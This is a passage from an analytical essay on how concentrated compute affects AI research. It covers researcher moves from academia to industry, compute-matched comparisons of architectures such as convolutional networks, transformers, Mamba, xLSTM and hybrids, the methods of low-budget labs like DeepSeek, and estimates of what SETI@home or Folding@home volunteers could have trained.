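Yue interprets this as an exchange in which companies give researchers data, engineers and computing power, and in return push them toward useful topics. But researchers with two posts can also divide their own ideas between them. Someone who wants to study both cancer and chatbots will take the cancer project to the university, which has a medical school, and the chatbot project to the company. The papers would differ just as much even if the company had not changed the researcher's plans. To find out whether it had, one would have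 to compare everything a person worked on before and after taking the company post.

The same sorting could affect the citation result, so Yue calls it a "conditional correlation." As a partial check, Yue looked only at papers whose teams included at least one earlier collaborator, since researchers are less likely to have picked those teams for a particular new idea. On the measure that had shown a 12% citation gain, the gain fell to about 11%.

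This design accounts for salary better than the others, because the same person draws both salaries in the year the papers appear. It does not separate the effect of compute from the effects of data, engineers or a famous company's publicity. Yue measures a company's resources by how many other papers it published that year. The citation gain was larger at companies that published more, but such companies tend to have more of all of these, as well as more colleagues who might cite the work.

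Secrecy could bias the result in either direction. If companies block weak papers, the published ones look better than the companies' research as a whole. If they block commercially valuable papers, some of the best work may be missing. Yue thinks companies are more likely to block valuable papers, since they have little reason to hide a paper just because scientists would find it dull.

The subject labels also come from the journal or conference where a paper appeared. Papers on transformers and on symbolic reasoning would both count as computer science, so the shift away from medicine is not evidence of which AI methods companies favour.

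### Leaving the university

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to confidential US Census records of their jobs and pay. They compared people who moved from a university to industry with people who moved from one university to another at the same age, in the same year and in the same field. The comparison leaves out people who stayed in their jobs, because they differ from people who move.

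Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry were publishing 64% fewer papers a year, getting about 530% more patents and earning 63% more, relative to the comparison group. The patent figure is large partly because academics get few patents. The chance of getting any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. The two groups had followed similar paths in the three years before the move, so those who went to industry had not already been publishing less and less. Some may still have decided to stop publishing when they took the job, which earlier records would not show.

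Researchers can publish less without doing less research or changing topic. Someone who keeps working on the same language model but is no longer allowed to write about it disappears from the publication record, which affects every study based on papers. Akcigit and colleagues report that by 2019 industry employed 68% of AI researchers in the United States and accounted for 95% of AI patents, but only 32% of AI papers. Paper counts therefore miss much of what company researchers do, especially where companies have the strongest reason to keep it secret.

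The study by Akcigit and colleagues gives much better evidence about pay than about compute. Between 2001 and 2021, earnings of the best-paid 1% of AI researchers rose from about $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. After 2017, the share of young academics who left each year for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share leaving for other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link this rise to the transformer, which appeared in 2017 and suited companies with a lot of data and hardware. Those companies could also pay more, so the timing does not separate the effect of hardware from the effect of pay. In a 2022 CSET survey, most academics did not regard compute as a major reason to leave.

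"Industry" in this study also means any employer outside higher education. Researchers under 30 mostly went to technical services or information companies, but those over 45 were more likely than younger leavers to go into health care. Few hospitals have large clusters of AI chips, yet researchers who join them count as having moved to industry. A useful test would compare researchers who joined companies with large data centres to those who joined banks, which also pay well but have far fewer chips. If both groups changed their research in the same way, compute would be an unlikely cause.

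Akcigit and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that researchers produced less novel work after moving to industry. Novelty bears more directly on the direction of research than a count of papers does. But employers decide what their staff may publish, and may be more willing to release routine work than their newest ideas.

### The link nobody has measured

Evidence is missing on how an AI researcher's choice of method changes when compute changes but pay, data and publication rules stay the same. Aldighieri and Malpassi's design would suit this question well because universities buy GPU clusters at different times, often with special grants or gifts, much as they bought computers in the 1950s. An economist could date the purchases, record how many GPU-hours each laboratory used, and sort its papers by method instead of subject.

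Public programmes that hand out computing time offer another way to isolate its effect. If a funder ranks 200 applications and supports the best 100, the applicants in places 91 to 100 should be very similar to those in places 101 to 110. Any difference in the methods they use over the next few years would then be due mostly to the compute. Unlike a lottery open to everyone, this comparison would leave out researchers who had not applied for compute.

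Measuring the effect of ownership would require comparing laboratories that have the same amount of compute on different terms, such as some that own their machines and others that depend on credits a cloud company can withdraw. A difference in what they studied would be evidence about concentration itself, which none of these studies provides.

Path dependence is a claim about lasting effects, which would be even harder to measure. Every university in Aldighieri and Malpassi's study had a computer by 1969, so after that there was no comparison group. Their method can show that early computers shifted research for about a decade, but not whether universities that got a computer in 1952 were still using different methods in 1980 from those that got one in 1965.

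## Tests of rival methods and low-budget laboratories

To find out what the field lost by neglecting a method, researchers can train it today with as much compute as the favoured method. If the two perform about equally well, the field lost little, and AI would probably have reached similar abilities with the neglected method. The two methods could still differ in running costs or in how easily people can inspect the resulting systems.

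Equal compute usually means an equal number of FLOP. That count doesn't measure how well a method suits the machine, which can determine which method performs better in practice, as it did for a chess network that programmers built for ordinary processors.

### Image recognition

Convolutional networks led image recognition for most of a decade after AlexNet. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and treats them as tokens. In the paper's tests, vision transformers needed a quarter to half as much compute as ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, to reach the same performance. Many researchers came to believe convolutional networks could not match vision transformers on very large image datasets.

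ResNets were an old design by then, so the comparison was partly between old and new engineering. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a more modern convolutional network that matched or outperformed a popular type of transformer of similar size and ran slightly faster.

In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind repeated the comparison on a larger budget. They trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, adapted them to ImageNet, and compared their performance with published results for vision transformers. The table gives training time in core hours on two generations of Google's chips.

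| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Hours on TPU-v4 | Hours on TPU-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.4% | 110,000 | 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 | Over 500,000 |

The convolutional network took slightly less computing time to train than the two closest transformers on the newer chip, and slightly more on the older one. (Smith and colleagues print its TPU-v3 figure as 250, which must mean 250,000.) A difference that is so small and varies with the chip gives little reason to call either design better. The transformers had trained on a slightly smaller collection, of 3 billion images, so this was not a side-by-side test, but the difference in data is unlikely to hide a large gap.

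This looks like what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence, because the field changed its preferred method when the old one would have worked about as well. Smith and colleagues conclude, like Sutton, that compute and data matter more than the design, as long as the design is sensible.

### Recurrent networks and hybrids

In language modeling, the transformer's main rival is the recurrent network, which it replaced because step-by-step updates left parallel chips idle. Newer designs such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba (a state-space model) avoid this problem. They still keep a running summary of the text, but their updates are simple enough that a chip can combine many steps at once.

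Suppose the summary is a single number S, and each token multiplies it by a and adds b. After two tokens the summary is

a₂ × (a₁ × S + b₁) + b₂ = (a₁a₂) × S + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

This is again one multiplication and one addition. Processors can therefore compute the combined numbers for many stretches of text at once, before S is known. The total work grows only in proportion to the length of the text, whereas a transformer's grows faster. Researchers had in effect rebuilt the recurrent network to suit the GPU. This suggests that the hardware influences the field more than any one method that runs on it.

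*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared Mamba-2 with a transformer, both with 8 billion parameters. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 17 points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and professional subjects. After a longer run of 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap was 1.37 points, and Mamba-2 had the higher average across all the tasks. A laboratory that could afford only the shorter run would have had good reason to drop Mamba-2.

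For *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 transformers, with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters. At every compute budget they tried, xLSTM had the lower loss. They attribute this to the fact that an xLSTM needs less compute to process text, so the same budget can train a larger network. Both kinds of model used the same data and training recipe, but the recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model and the transformer was a 2023 design. Three of the five researchers also had posts at NXAI, a company that works on xLSTM.

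A low loss can also hide particular weaknesses. A transformer layer keeps a record of every earlier token, which for a 32,000-token text can take 512 mebibytes of memory. The kind of recurrent layer that Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) used in *Olmo Hybrid* has to fit everything into about one mebibyte. *Olmo Hybrid* reports tests of small models on short programs. When a program stored 128 binary values and then looked one up, a purely recurrent network gave the right value only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The transformer looked up values almost perfectly but did poorly when a program changed its variables many times, which the recurrent network handled well. A hybrid with both kinds of layer could do both tasks. It could also do a task that combined them, on which the other two models got worse as the programs grew longer.

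Merrill and colleagues then ran what appears to be the largest closely matched public test. They took Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters, replaced three-quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones, and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the transformer's final MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer.

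The hybrid and Olmo 3 were not perfectly matched. The hybrid had 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 had 6.8 billion, and they received somewhat different data after the main training. On one test of long documents, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but the hybrid used a different technique for extending the length of text it could handle. With Olmo 3's technique, it scored 76.9. The savings during the main training are the most reliable part of the result.

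A set of smaller, fully controlled runs supports it. Merrill and colleagues described the loss of each design with the formula

L = E + A / N^0.22 + B / D^0.22,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and E the loss that remains with unlimited resources. B, the part that depends on data, was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To shrink that part of the loss equally, the transformer needs (94.9 ÷ 83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times, as many tokens. The overall advantage is less certain. At 10²² FLOP the projected loss was 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the margin of error on the difference includes zero.

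A factor of two is worth a lot of money to a company, but AI developers have been more than doubling their compute every year. If the field had preferred hybrids from the start, it might have reached today's abilities some months earlier.

### How large the tests were

These comparisons are small by the standards of the leading developers. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) introduces a new recurrent design and tests it against recent rivals such as Mamba-3, using models with only 1.5 billion parameters. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens. The compute figures below are estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, except those for xLSTM, which come from Beck and colleagues.

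| Work | Largest model | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* | 1.5 billion parameters | 100 billion | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Beck and colleagues | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.5 × 10²² |
| *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* | 8 billion | 3.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Merrill and colleagues | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ |
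| *DeepSeek-V4* (not a comparison) | 49 billion in use per token | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The largest fair test therefore used a little less compute than GPT-3 did in 2020, and about one-fortieth as much as DeepSeek's model.

Purely recurrent language models have stayed small. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) puts Mamba, RWKV and a related design all below 15 billion parameters. Hybrids have grown much larger. In July, Kimi (2026), the AI service of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, announced K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of K3's 93 layers use linear attention, a close relative of the recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid, and the other 24 use full attention. The 2026 designs that paper examined also typically used full attention in a quarter of their layers.

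K3 came close to the best models of the time. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that it was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work. So a mostly linear design can work at very large scale, although nobody has published results for a plain transformer trained on the same budget. *Kimi K3* (2026), the model's technical report, reports a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over the previous Kimi model, but Moonshot had also changed the data, the training recipe and several other parts of the design.

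All of these rivals are closely related to the transformer. They learn in the same way and use nearly the same arithmetic, so the tests suggest that AI would look much the same if another neural network had become dominant. The tests offer no evidence about programs that reason with explicit rules. Researchers would have to invent a way for such a program to use 10²³ FLOP.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

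Mamba-2's two MMLU results raise the more general problem that a method's advantage can depend on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had less than doubled its efficiency.

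Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to transformers. Their estimate for all improvements combined was 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total came from two changes that matter more in larger runs: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

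Suppose a new method needs twice as much compute as an old one to match its results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and that its efficiency relative to the old method grows with the fourth root of the budget. The two methods would be equally efficient at 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the new one would be five times as efficient at 10²⁰. A small laboratory limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility and conclude that limits on compute may keep researchers from discovering good ideas as well as from using them.

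This is probably the best argument that concentrated compute affects which methods survive. The effect would not show up in publication counts, because the small laboratory would have reasonable evidence against the idea and might never write it up.

A laboratory with little computing power can still test a rival method by training several small models of increasing size and checking whether the method is catching up with the established one. Merrill and colleagues fitted a formula to models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and it predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter hybrid to within 0.3% and that of a 32-billion-parameter transformer to within 1.7%. The original transformer set translation records after training on only eight GPUs.

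But small training runs can also mislead well-funded labs. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used them to derive a rule for dividing a growing computing budget between a larger model and more data, and the rule gave too little to data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models. DeepMind corrected the rule in 2022 in its Chinchilla paper.

Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolated a long way, from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and they warn that the exact multiples are sensitive to small errors in the trend. They found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs, so the LSTM may have done badly partly because nobody had learned to tune it at scale, which is a common problem when testing neglected methods.

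Gundlach and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Beck and colleagues, who found that a recurrent network, xLSTM, outperformed the transformer. But xLSTM is a recent redesign, while Gundlach and colleagues deliberately used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012. The field was probably right to abandon the old LSTM in 2017, but it may have been slow to develop a better one. With more compute, people who still believed in recurrent networks could have done so a few years earlier.

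### Laboratories with less compute

A shortage of compute might also push a laboratory toward methods that richer ones ignore. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers companies, most of them Chinese or developers of open models, with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

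A poorer company has to save compute and loses less money when an unusual training run fails, so it has some reason to take risks, but it can afford fewer experiments. Epoch AI doubts that poorer laboratories will out-invent richer ones. It points out that Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, developed modern transformer language models and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

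Low-budget laboratories can also catch up by copying published ideas or by distillation, which means training a model on answers written by a stronger model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap in compute severalfold without closing it. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. The distilled model can have a different architecture from the original, but a company that relies on distillation is still aiming for abilities that the leading companies' models already have.

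DeepSeek has published an unusual amount about how it works with limited hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the company trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between these chips from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to comply with US export rules.

DeepSeek's largest saving came from a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks ("experts") and sends each token to only a few of them. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Training it takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all 405 billion of its parameters every time. But these figures compare two finished products, and Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of only about two times for the general efficiency gain from a mixture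 of experts.

The slow links affected details of the design but did not lead DeepSeek to build a different kind of model. In V3, the company limited how many machines could hold the experts for a single token, to reduce the data sent between machines. It removed this limit in V4, after reorganizing how the machines divide the work.

*DeepSeek-V4* still describes a transformer. Its attention layers compress the record of earlier tokens and use only parts of it. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model does 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor and needs 10% as much memory for that record. DeepSeek calls the design bold, but says that "to minimize risk" it kept many parts it had already tested. It estimates that V4's reasoning is three to six months behind that of the best models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes further compression and lower running costs.

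So DeepSeek's chip shortage mostly led to a cheaper version of the same method. Moonshot's K3 moved further from the standard transformer, but it was a much larger model, and Moonshot did not sell it at a discount.

These companies are an imperfect test of what would happen if every laboratory were poor, because they had richer ones to follow. They could see that large language models worked, copy the methods and train on the stronger models' answers. If nobody had had ten times their compute, there would have been no stronger model to distil, and they might have searched more widely for other methods.

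### Paying for exploration

Concentrated ownership of computing power has not stopped companies from testing alternatives that run on the usual chips. Google DeepMind ran the convolutional test, and Nvidia has trained its own hybrid language models. Three of the people behind Olmo Hybrid worked for Lambda, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both free to download, also use full attention in only some of their layers. Chip owners have more reason to like a design that does more with their existing hardware than one that would make it unnecessary.

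Outside investors can fund ideas further from the mainstream, and Moonshot and NXAI build products on designs other than the standard transformer. But a start-up whose method needs AI chips must still compete for them with companies that train transformers, in a market that a few chip owners dominate.

Exploration has also become more expensive because researchers now hand part of the work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. The median was $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), and just over $600 in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026).

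At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, which is more than the best-paid 1% of academic AI researchers earned in 2021. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, which widens the gap between its staff and a university group that has to pay those prices. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their agents for three months.

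Agents could make unusual methods easier to try by writing and tuning chip code for them, but researchers who can't afford agents still have to write it themselves. Capsule networks, for example, lacked well-tuned chip code. According to Kimi, an early version of K3 did most of the chip-code tuning for Moonshot's team late in the model's development. Agents are still unreliable at some related tasks. OpenAI estimates that its own succeed only 25% of the time at writing the software that serves models to users.

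## Calculations of what volunteer computers could have trained

Rough arithmetic can test whether volunteers' computers could have produced useful language models years sooner. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a good starting point because it was one of the first models to write passable paragraphs and needed far less compute than its successors.

### GPT-2 in 2005

OpenAI did not publish how much compute it used to train GPT-2. The blogger Dynomight compares four estimates, which range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and chooses 10²¹. The lowest is probably too low, because it assumes one pass through the training text and OpenAI made several. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters on about 110 billion tokens, or roughly ten passes through its 40 gigabytes of text.

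A computer that could do this existed thirteen years before GPT-2. IBM built the $290 million BlueGene/L for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. By November 2005 it could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that speed, 10²¹ FLOP would take about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

The job would have taken 41 days only if every processor did useful work every second. Large training runs often get only 30–40% of a machine's top speed, and at 30% the job would have taken about 137 days. The uncertainty about GPT-2 makes a bigger difference. At 30% of full speed, the lowest of the four estimates gives 26 days and the highest nearly a year. A laboratory that wanted the result badly enough could have run the job even for a year.

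### What SETI@home could do

SETI@home had reportedly done the same amount of arithmetic even earlier. According to distributedcomputing.info's *Active Distributed Computing Projects*, a listing from late 2002, the project passed 10²¹ operations on September 26, 2001. The listing presumably repeats the project's own count, but the figure is believable. SETI@home had launched in May 1999, so it needed an average of only 13 trillion operations a second to get there. The listing gives its speed as 71 trillion a second, and CERN Courier later put it at more than 60 trillion, on about a million PCs. (The 71 trillion can't be an average since launch, because the total would then have been about 5 × 10²¹.)

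A second check uses processor time, of which volunteers had given more than a million years by June 2002. To do 10²¹ operations in a million years of processor time, each processor would have needed to average about 32 million operations a second, which an ordinary PC of the time could easily manage.

Better measurements exist for 2006. Anderson and Fedak, in *The Computational and Storage Potential of Volunteer Computing*, studied 331,785 machines that had recently returned work to SETI@home. On a standard speed test the machines averaged 1.6 billion operations a second, or 535 trillion altogether. The project could use much less than that:

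- The average machine was running the project's software 81% of the time, and its owner let the software work for 84% of that time.
- Other programs took about a tenth of the processor's time, and other volunteer projects took about 8% of what was left.
- The project ran every job on two machines and compared the answers, which halved the useful output.

Multiplying these together leaves 28%, or about 150 trillion operations a second. At that speed, SETI@home would have taken 77 days to do the arithmetic used to train GPT-2. At the lower sustained rate of 95.5 trillion given in Anderson and Fedak's conclusion, it would have taken 121 days. Anderson and Fedak also estimated that only about one PC in a thousand took part in any volunteer project, and thought that share could grow tenfold or a hundredfold if projects covered more subjects and had better publicity.

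SETI@home's volunteer computers had a combined raw arithmetic speed comparable to that of BlueGene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer. But that total came from several hundred thousand separate PCs, while BlueGene/L was a single machine with fast internal links.

### Memory and modems

GPT-2 would not have fitted in the memory of an ordinary home computer. The average SETI@home machine in 2006 had 0.8 gigabytes, and GPT-2's parameters alone take up 6 gigabytes when stored at 4 bytes each. Training with the usual modern method takes 24 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine must also hold each parameter's gradient and two running averages that help set the size of its next adjustment. That method dates from 2014, but an older one without the running averages would still have needed 12 gigabytes.

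Slow connections were an even bigger problem. A 56 kbit/s modem, standard in homes around 2000, would have taken about ten days to download the parameters once. By 2006 the average SETI@home machine downloaded at 289 kbit/s, which would have cut this to about two days.

Training GPT-2 on the 2006 pool would have taken more than 2,000 years, even if every PC had had enough memory for simple data parallelism. With half a million tokens per training step, each machine would have finished its share of the arithmetic in about eight seconds. It would then have spent nearly four days sending its update and receiving the combined one, even if it could upload as fast as it downloaded. GPT-2 needs about 220,000 such steps.

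Pipeline parallelism, which splits a model across a chain of machines, would have shortened the run to around 80 years. Thirty average machines could have held the model between them if each had devoted all its memory to it, and the pool had enough machines for about 11,000 such chains. Each machine would then have exchanged updates for only a thirtieth of the model, which takes about three hours. But if each machine is running 81% of the time, independently of the others, all thirty machines in a chain are running together only about 0.2% of the time, so the organizers would have needed a great many spares.

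Recent methods of sharing updates less often could cut the communication several hundredfold, at some cost in quality, but nobody had them in 2006.

Anderson and Fedak argue that volunteers could handle much more data than the roughly 25 kilobytes per hour of processor time that SETI@home sent them. They calculate that volunteers could still supply tens or hundreds of trillions of operations a second for jobs that need 100 or even 1,000 megabytes per hour. Training GPT-2 with simple data parallelism would have needed about 3 million megabytes per hour of processor time.

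BOINC is the software that SETI@home and many similar projects came to use. In *A brief history of BOINC* (2022), SETI@home co-founder David Anderson described the work that suits volunteer computing as many independent jobs, with memory needs and file sizes that a home computer can handle. Training one large model meets none of these conditions, and more volunteers would not have helped, because each PC would still have had too little memory.

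### The model one PC could train

Training a separate small model on each PC would have suited volunteers much better. In 2002 climateprediction.net, a climate project with unusually heavy demands, asked for at least 128 megabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is enough for a model with 8 million parameters. The real limit would have been lower, because Windows and the intermediate results of training also need memory.

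DeepMind's Chinchilla rule is to train on about 20 tokens (words or word-pieces) per parameter, so an 8-million-parameter model needs about 160 million tokens. Training then takes 6 × 8 million × 160 million, or about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The average SETI@home machine in 2006 sustained almost exactly 10⁹ FLOP per second, after allowing for the time it was off or busy, so it would have finished in roughly three months. Machines still running Windows 98 were less than half as fast on the speed test and would have taken about seven months.

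Three months is a long time for one job, but Climateprediction.net's jobs took up to six months on some volunteers' computers, and Anderson added a way to send in partial results. Training would have needed this, because the average SETI@home machine stayed with the project for only 91 days, a figure that is somewhat too low because it leaves out machines that were still active. When a volunteer left, another could have continued from the last saved copy. A 128-megabyte copy would have taken about five hours to send over a modem, or one hour at the average speed in 2006.

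The organizers could also have checked the results with little computation, by testing each returned model on text it had not seen. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *SETI@home*, explain that different processors round numbers slightly differently, and that the differences build up over a long calculation. SETI@home therefore accepted two answers that nearly matched. But after three months of training, two machines that had both done the work correctly could have ended up with quite different parameters, so comparing them would not have been a useful check. Without the duplicate jobs, the 2006 pool could have trained more than a million of these small models a year.

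A model with 8 million parameters could suggest the next word on a phone, or help a speech recognizer choose between "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach", but it could not answer questions on a wide range of subjects or stay on topic for a page. If it has a vocabulary of 20,000 word-pieces and represents each one with 256 numbers, the vocabulary alone uses about 5 million parameters, which leaves room for about three transformer layers.

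Small models do better on a narrow task. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li showed that models with fewer than 10 million parameters can write short, mostly coherent stories for young children. But those models learned from stories written by much larger language models, and nobody could have produced that training text in 2002.

The average home computer of 2006 was too slow to train the largest model it could hold. Its full memory could have held about 51 million parameters. Compute rises with the square of model size if the amount of text grows in proportion, so training a model of that size would have taken about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or ten years on that computer.

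### Folding@home in 2020

By 2020 many volunteers had gaming cards, which are much faster at this arithmetic. The coronavirus also gave them a new reason to help. Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move, began studying the virus that year and grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts Folding@home's peak at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, the network would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. If volunteers could have used the network to train a model, they would have had GPT-4's compute three years early.

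The peak figure is too high for this purpose, partly because of how Folding@home counts operations. A graphics card can calculate an exponential in one step, while an ordinary processor needs many. *FLOPS*, Folding@home's explanation of its statistics, counts an exponential as 1 "native" operation or as 20 "x86" operations (x86 is the usual type of PC processor). Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which count as one operation either way, so the native figure is the relevant one. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) reproduces the project's table for March 25, 2020, which gives 0.77 × 10¹⁸ native operations a second and 1.55 × 10¹⁸ x86 operations a second. The headlines used the higher number. If the April peak was also counted in x86 operations, it should be cut in half.

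The project's public statistics also included every machine that had returned work in the previous 50 days, even if its owner had since switched it off. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues used a three-day window in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (2021). They counted about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores at the peak, and put the total at 1.01 × 10¹⁸ x86 operations a second. Based on their figures for each device, the total in native operations is about half that.

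| Basis | FLOP per second | Total over 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reported peak | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Reported peak, converted to native operations | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Three-day count, native operations | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Three-day count, with 30% of the speed usable | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed slow devices. They assumed each graphics card could do 1.7 trillion native operations a second, when a good gaming card from 2014 could do 5 trillion. All the rows are based on the assumption that volunteers would have kept up the peak for 100 days, which is optimistic for a surge of public interest. SETI@home's numbers fell once newspapers lost interest, and its move to new software in the mid-2000s caused about half of its roughly 600,000 volunteers to leave.

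Even the last row is more than four times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, so the volunteers of 2020 had enough raw computing power. But Folding@home's jobs were completely independent. A volunteer's machine contacted the servers when it started a job and again when it finished, tens of minutes to a few days later.

An 8-gigabyte gaming card had enough memory to train a model with about 500 million parameters, a third of GPT-2's size. Epoch AI calculates that a typical home connection today, uploading 60 megabits a second, could exchange updates for a model of about that size in ten minutes. Folding@home's servers would have been the bottleneck. At the peak, results were arriving at about 6 terabytes an hour, and staff had to shift some of their effort from setting up projects to moving data off the servers, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the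 top 500 supercomputers combined*. One update from each of 280,000 cards would have totaled 560 terabytes, which would have taken nearly four days to arrive at that rate.

By then it was also too late for volunteers to make the discovery, because companies already knew that large models were worth building. GPT-2 had been out for a year, and OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. A volunteer project might still have given the public a large model of its own.

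### Whether ideas or compute were missing

BlueGene/L had the compute, memory and fast links that home computers lacked, but nobody trained a language model like GPT-2 on it. This is strong evidence that compute was not the only thing missing in 2005.

Text was probably the smallest obstacle. In 2006 Google published counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages, more than a hundred times as much text as GPT-2 used, though one of Dynomight's readers doubted that anyone could have collected even 40 gigabytes at the time. Choosing good text would have been harder. OpenAI used web pages recommended by users of the discussion site Reddit, which opened only in 2005. A volunteer project would have had to gather and sort its own pages, but many home computers could have shared that work.

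The missing methods mattered much more. Dynomight lists several that researchers lacked in 2005, including the transformer and modern ways of setting the step size and splitting text into tokens. The best available substitute for the transformer was the LSTM, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate needs 29 times as much compute as a transformer in small experiments and 352 times as much at a large 2023 budget. GPT-2's compute budget lies between the two, so by these estimates BlueGene/L would have needed between 3 and 40 years at full speed to match GPT-2 with an LSTM.

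Dynomight thinks there is a deeper reason, because the absence of these methods also needs explaining. The Romans never tried to cross the Atlantic, but they might well have learned to build better ships if they had found a chest of gold labelled as coming from an island in the middle of it. In 2005 researchers had no such evidence of a reward. They did not know how to improve language models, how much it would cost, how long it would take or how good the results would be. By contrast, when the Moon landing was proposed in 1961, engineers understood the physics and everyone could see what success would look like.

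Dynomight also imagines that civilization collapses and that people rebuild the technology of 2005 a thousand years later. They remember nothing about language models except that 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a useful one. Dynomight thinks they would build one sooner than we did, but admits that this is debatable. I think a guaranteed result would probably attract money, but the builders would still have to find the methods. Judging by the LSTM figures, going ahead without those methods would take much more computing.

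Dynomight's account also gives a reason to think volunteers might have made a difference. As compute got cheaper, researchers could afford more experiments with larger models. Promising results attracted more people, who had more ideas and brought in more money. Volunteers' computers would have been cheaper still, so they might have started this cycle earlier and shown that larger models were worth pursuing. Anderson hoped that volunteer computing would help scientists whose work funding agencies did not favour, which would have included those working on neural language models in 2005.

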